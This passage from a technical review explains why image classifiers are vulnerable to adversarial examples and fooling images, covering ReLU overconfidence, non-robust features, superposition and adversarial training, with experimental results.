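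Their results also bear on the 2015 suggestion that a generative model might resist fooling. The generative model they tested misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of perturbed ones. However, the test used altered digits rather than images made from scratch, and they left open whether another kind of generative training would do better.

The linear account is probably incomplete. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples, and that the examples affecting deep networks should differ from those affecting linear classifiers. Many dimensions make a large total effect possible, but its size depends on the trained weights.

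### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result. ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, divide all the possible inputs of a network such as AlexNet or a ResNet into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the activation for class i is a linear function of the input:

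a_i(x) = v_i · x + b_i

Now multiply every value in x by a growing factor t. Beyond some point, the input stays in one region for good, and the lead of class i over class j is

t (v_i − v_j) · x + (b_i − b_j)

This lead grows without limit for whichever class has the largest v_i · x. Softmax confidence depends only on such leads, so it approaches 100%. If the leading class gained 0.5 on each of the other 999 classes every time t rose by 1, by t = 30 its lead would be about 15 and its confidence 99.97%. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same v in any region. Rescaling the confidences afterwards does not stop the highest one from approaching 100%.

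The proof does not depend on what the features represent. A ReLU network that recognized every fox by its complete structure would still assign some class a probability close to 1 as t grew. So this account, too, is not evidence for or against the few-features hypothesis.

The paper also explains less about fooling images than its title suggests. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Gupta and colleagues' nearly black images do not rely on ever larger pixel values, and the transformer, which was the easiest network to fool with static, is not piecewise linear as the theorem requires.

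To reduce confidence in strange pictures, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for them. The networks still gave confident answers to pictures close to the noise. When the researchers also searched near each noise image for the picture that made the network most confident, and trained on that, confidence fell on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Neither remedy requires a network to learn more about objects, so lower confidence in strange pictures would not be evidence that it had.

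### Useful features that people cannot see

In the worked example, the weak cues say nothing about the class in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many real cues of this kind do predict the class. With two classes labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on average:

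E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps to classify photographs, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness in classification, whether or not they are robust.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, the researchers built a training set in which nearly all the labels look wrong:

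1. They altered each training photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class.
2. They gave the altered picture that class as its label. A picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "frog".
3. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
4. They tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new class was chosen at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as always turning dogs into frogs. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

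| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the stronger result because every picture of a dog in that training set is labeled "frog". A network that relied on a dog's visible features would therefore call ordinary dogs frogs. A network trained on this set can label ordinary dogs correctly only by using the faint features that the perturbations added to pictures labeled "dog".

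The random-label version is weaker evidence, because the perturbations may also have slightly strengthened robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10 using only features known to be robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so those features could explain part of the original result. With the fixed rule it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

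Not every perturbation contains useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fooled one network 98.6% of the time but had the intended effect on a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time. Perturbations made in the usual way had the intended effect on the copy 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment with the fixed rule. Networks trained on the usual perturbations classified 23.7% of the ordinary photographs correctly, while those trained on the new ones classified only 2.5% correctly. The new perturbations evidently depended on quirks of the single network they were made to fool.

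Nakkiran also gives an example in which the data contain no fragile features. The task is to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. The pixels are slightly noisy, and 10% of the training pictures have wrong labels. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. An 18-layer ResNet trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels gave a different answer for almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from later fitting the wrong labels.

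In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. If so, removing the ones that arise by accident would not remove the vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They perturbed pictures to fool one ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then measured how much the outputs of four separately trained copies changed. If the outputs changed about as much as they would between real pictures of the two classes, the perturbation had probably altered features of the data. If they hardly changed, it had probably exploited an accident. When perturbations were limited to 3 brightness steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful ones changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth of the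 usual difference between the two classes. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% did.

The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, but under Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, one network may learn headlights and another wheels. A perturbation that altered a real feature used mainly by one network could then be mistaken for an accident of that network. The 2015 fooling images probably exploit both shared features and peculiarities of one network, since two copies of AlexNet agreed on many of the images but not all.

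Researchers also disagree about how general the useful features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should count as features, and examines them across different kinds of training, not just in classifiers trained on labels.

This account partly supports the few-features hypothesis. The relabeling experiment shows that features unrelated to visible structure can be enough to classify many photographs, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. But the experiment does not support the idea that the features are few, or show that networks fail to learn structure as well. As Ilyas and colleagues describe training, a tail or a pair of ears is another useful feature that a network can learn along with the invisible ones.

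### Features that share directions

The weak cues might also come from the way a network stores its features. In superposition, as in the InceptionV1 units that respond to both dogs and cars, a layer represents more features than it has units. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i (a list of numbers of length 1), the layer's activations are roughly the sum of a_i v_i over all features. A later unit that reads feature j then receives

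v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum on the right is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer with n units can have at most n perpendicular directions. Suppose 200 other features each overlap with "fox ears" by 0.05. If a photograph activates four of them fully, they add at most 0.2 to the reading for fox ears. An optimized image that activates all 200 at a tenth of full strength adds 1.0, as much as a real pair of ears would.

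*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but it left open how much this explains vulnerability in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training on perturbed inputs reduced both the packing and the vulnerability.

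No one can yet adjust superposition directly in a large network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robust training. The more robust the network, the more accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with a fixed number of active features. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But robust training might also leave less information in the activations, which would make them easier to reconstruct. Adversarial images activated more features than ordinary ones, with an average of 351 compared with 126 in the last stage, as the interference account predicts.

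In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the most effective perturbation for a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. The perturbations found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had enough units to keep the class directions perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbation. Perturbations that fooled one network also fooled others 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% of the time otherwise.

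Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. Overlaps between the class directions correlated with each perturbation's effects on the other classes at 0.89 when that layer had only two numbers for the ten classes, but at 0.16 when it had ten. Strong regularization, which keeps weights small, could raise the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. AlexNet computes its 1,000 class scores from 4,096 activations, so its class directions need not overlap, although features in earlier layers may.

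The superposition explanation implies that networks learn many features, which contradicts the few-features hypothesis. Interference is strongest in networks that store many features in little space, so under this explanation a network can be easy to fool because it has learned so many. The explanation does not settle whether any of those features represent global structure, since interference could affect both "fox ears" and "ears above a snout".

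### What adversarial training changes

Ilyas and colleagues explain why adversarial training changes the weight of each feature, using a simple case with two classes. Suppose that a feature's values vary around +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with variance σ², and that the features vary independently. Ordinary training gives each one the weight μ/σ². A faint feature can therefore receive an enormous weight if it is consistent enough. Robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces σ² with a larger value:

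σ_r² = σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

The number λ generally falls as training allows larger perturbations. With λ = 10, two example features come out as follows:

| | Coarse feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average value μ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance σ² | 1 | 0.001 |
| Weight after ordinary training | 1 | 100 |
| Weight after robust training | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Average contribution after ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
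| Average contribution after robust training | 0.84 | 0.09 |

A change of 0.2 moves the faint feature from 0.1 to −0.1. After ordinary training, that changes its contribution from +10 to −10 and reverses the answer. After robust training, its contribution changes only from +0.09 to −0.09, and the coarse feature still determines the answer. Robust training lowers accuracy here, as it does on ImageNet, because the faint feature alone would be right 99.9% of the time and the coarse one only 84%.

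In this calculation, a feature keeps its influence if small pixel changes cannot reverse it. A large area of blue sky meets that condition as well as a horse's outline does, so the calculation does not favor global structure. This may be why Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier associated "horse" with blue sky, and why adversarial training hardly raised the Configural Shape Score.

Measurements on trained networks support the main idea. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest change per pixel that altered the features shared by copies of a network. On CIFAR-10, this change averaged 0.013 for ordinary networks and 0.051 for robust ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. It reduced the share of perturbations that exploited accidents rather than shared features,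 but the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013.

Changing the training pictures improves robustness less than adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this and allowed changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the network classified only 2.0% of perturbed pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful perturbations again altered features shared by copies of the network, so the networks had learned fragile features even from pictures designed to leave them out.
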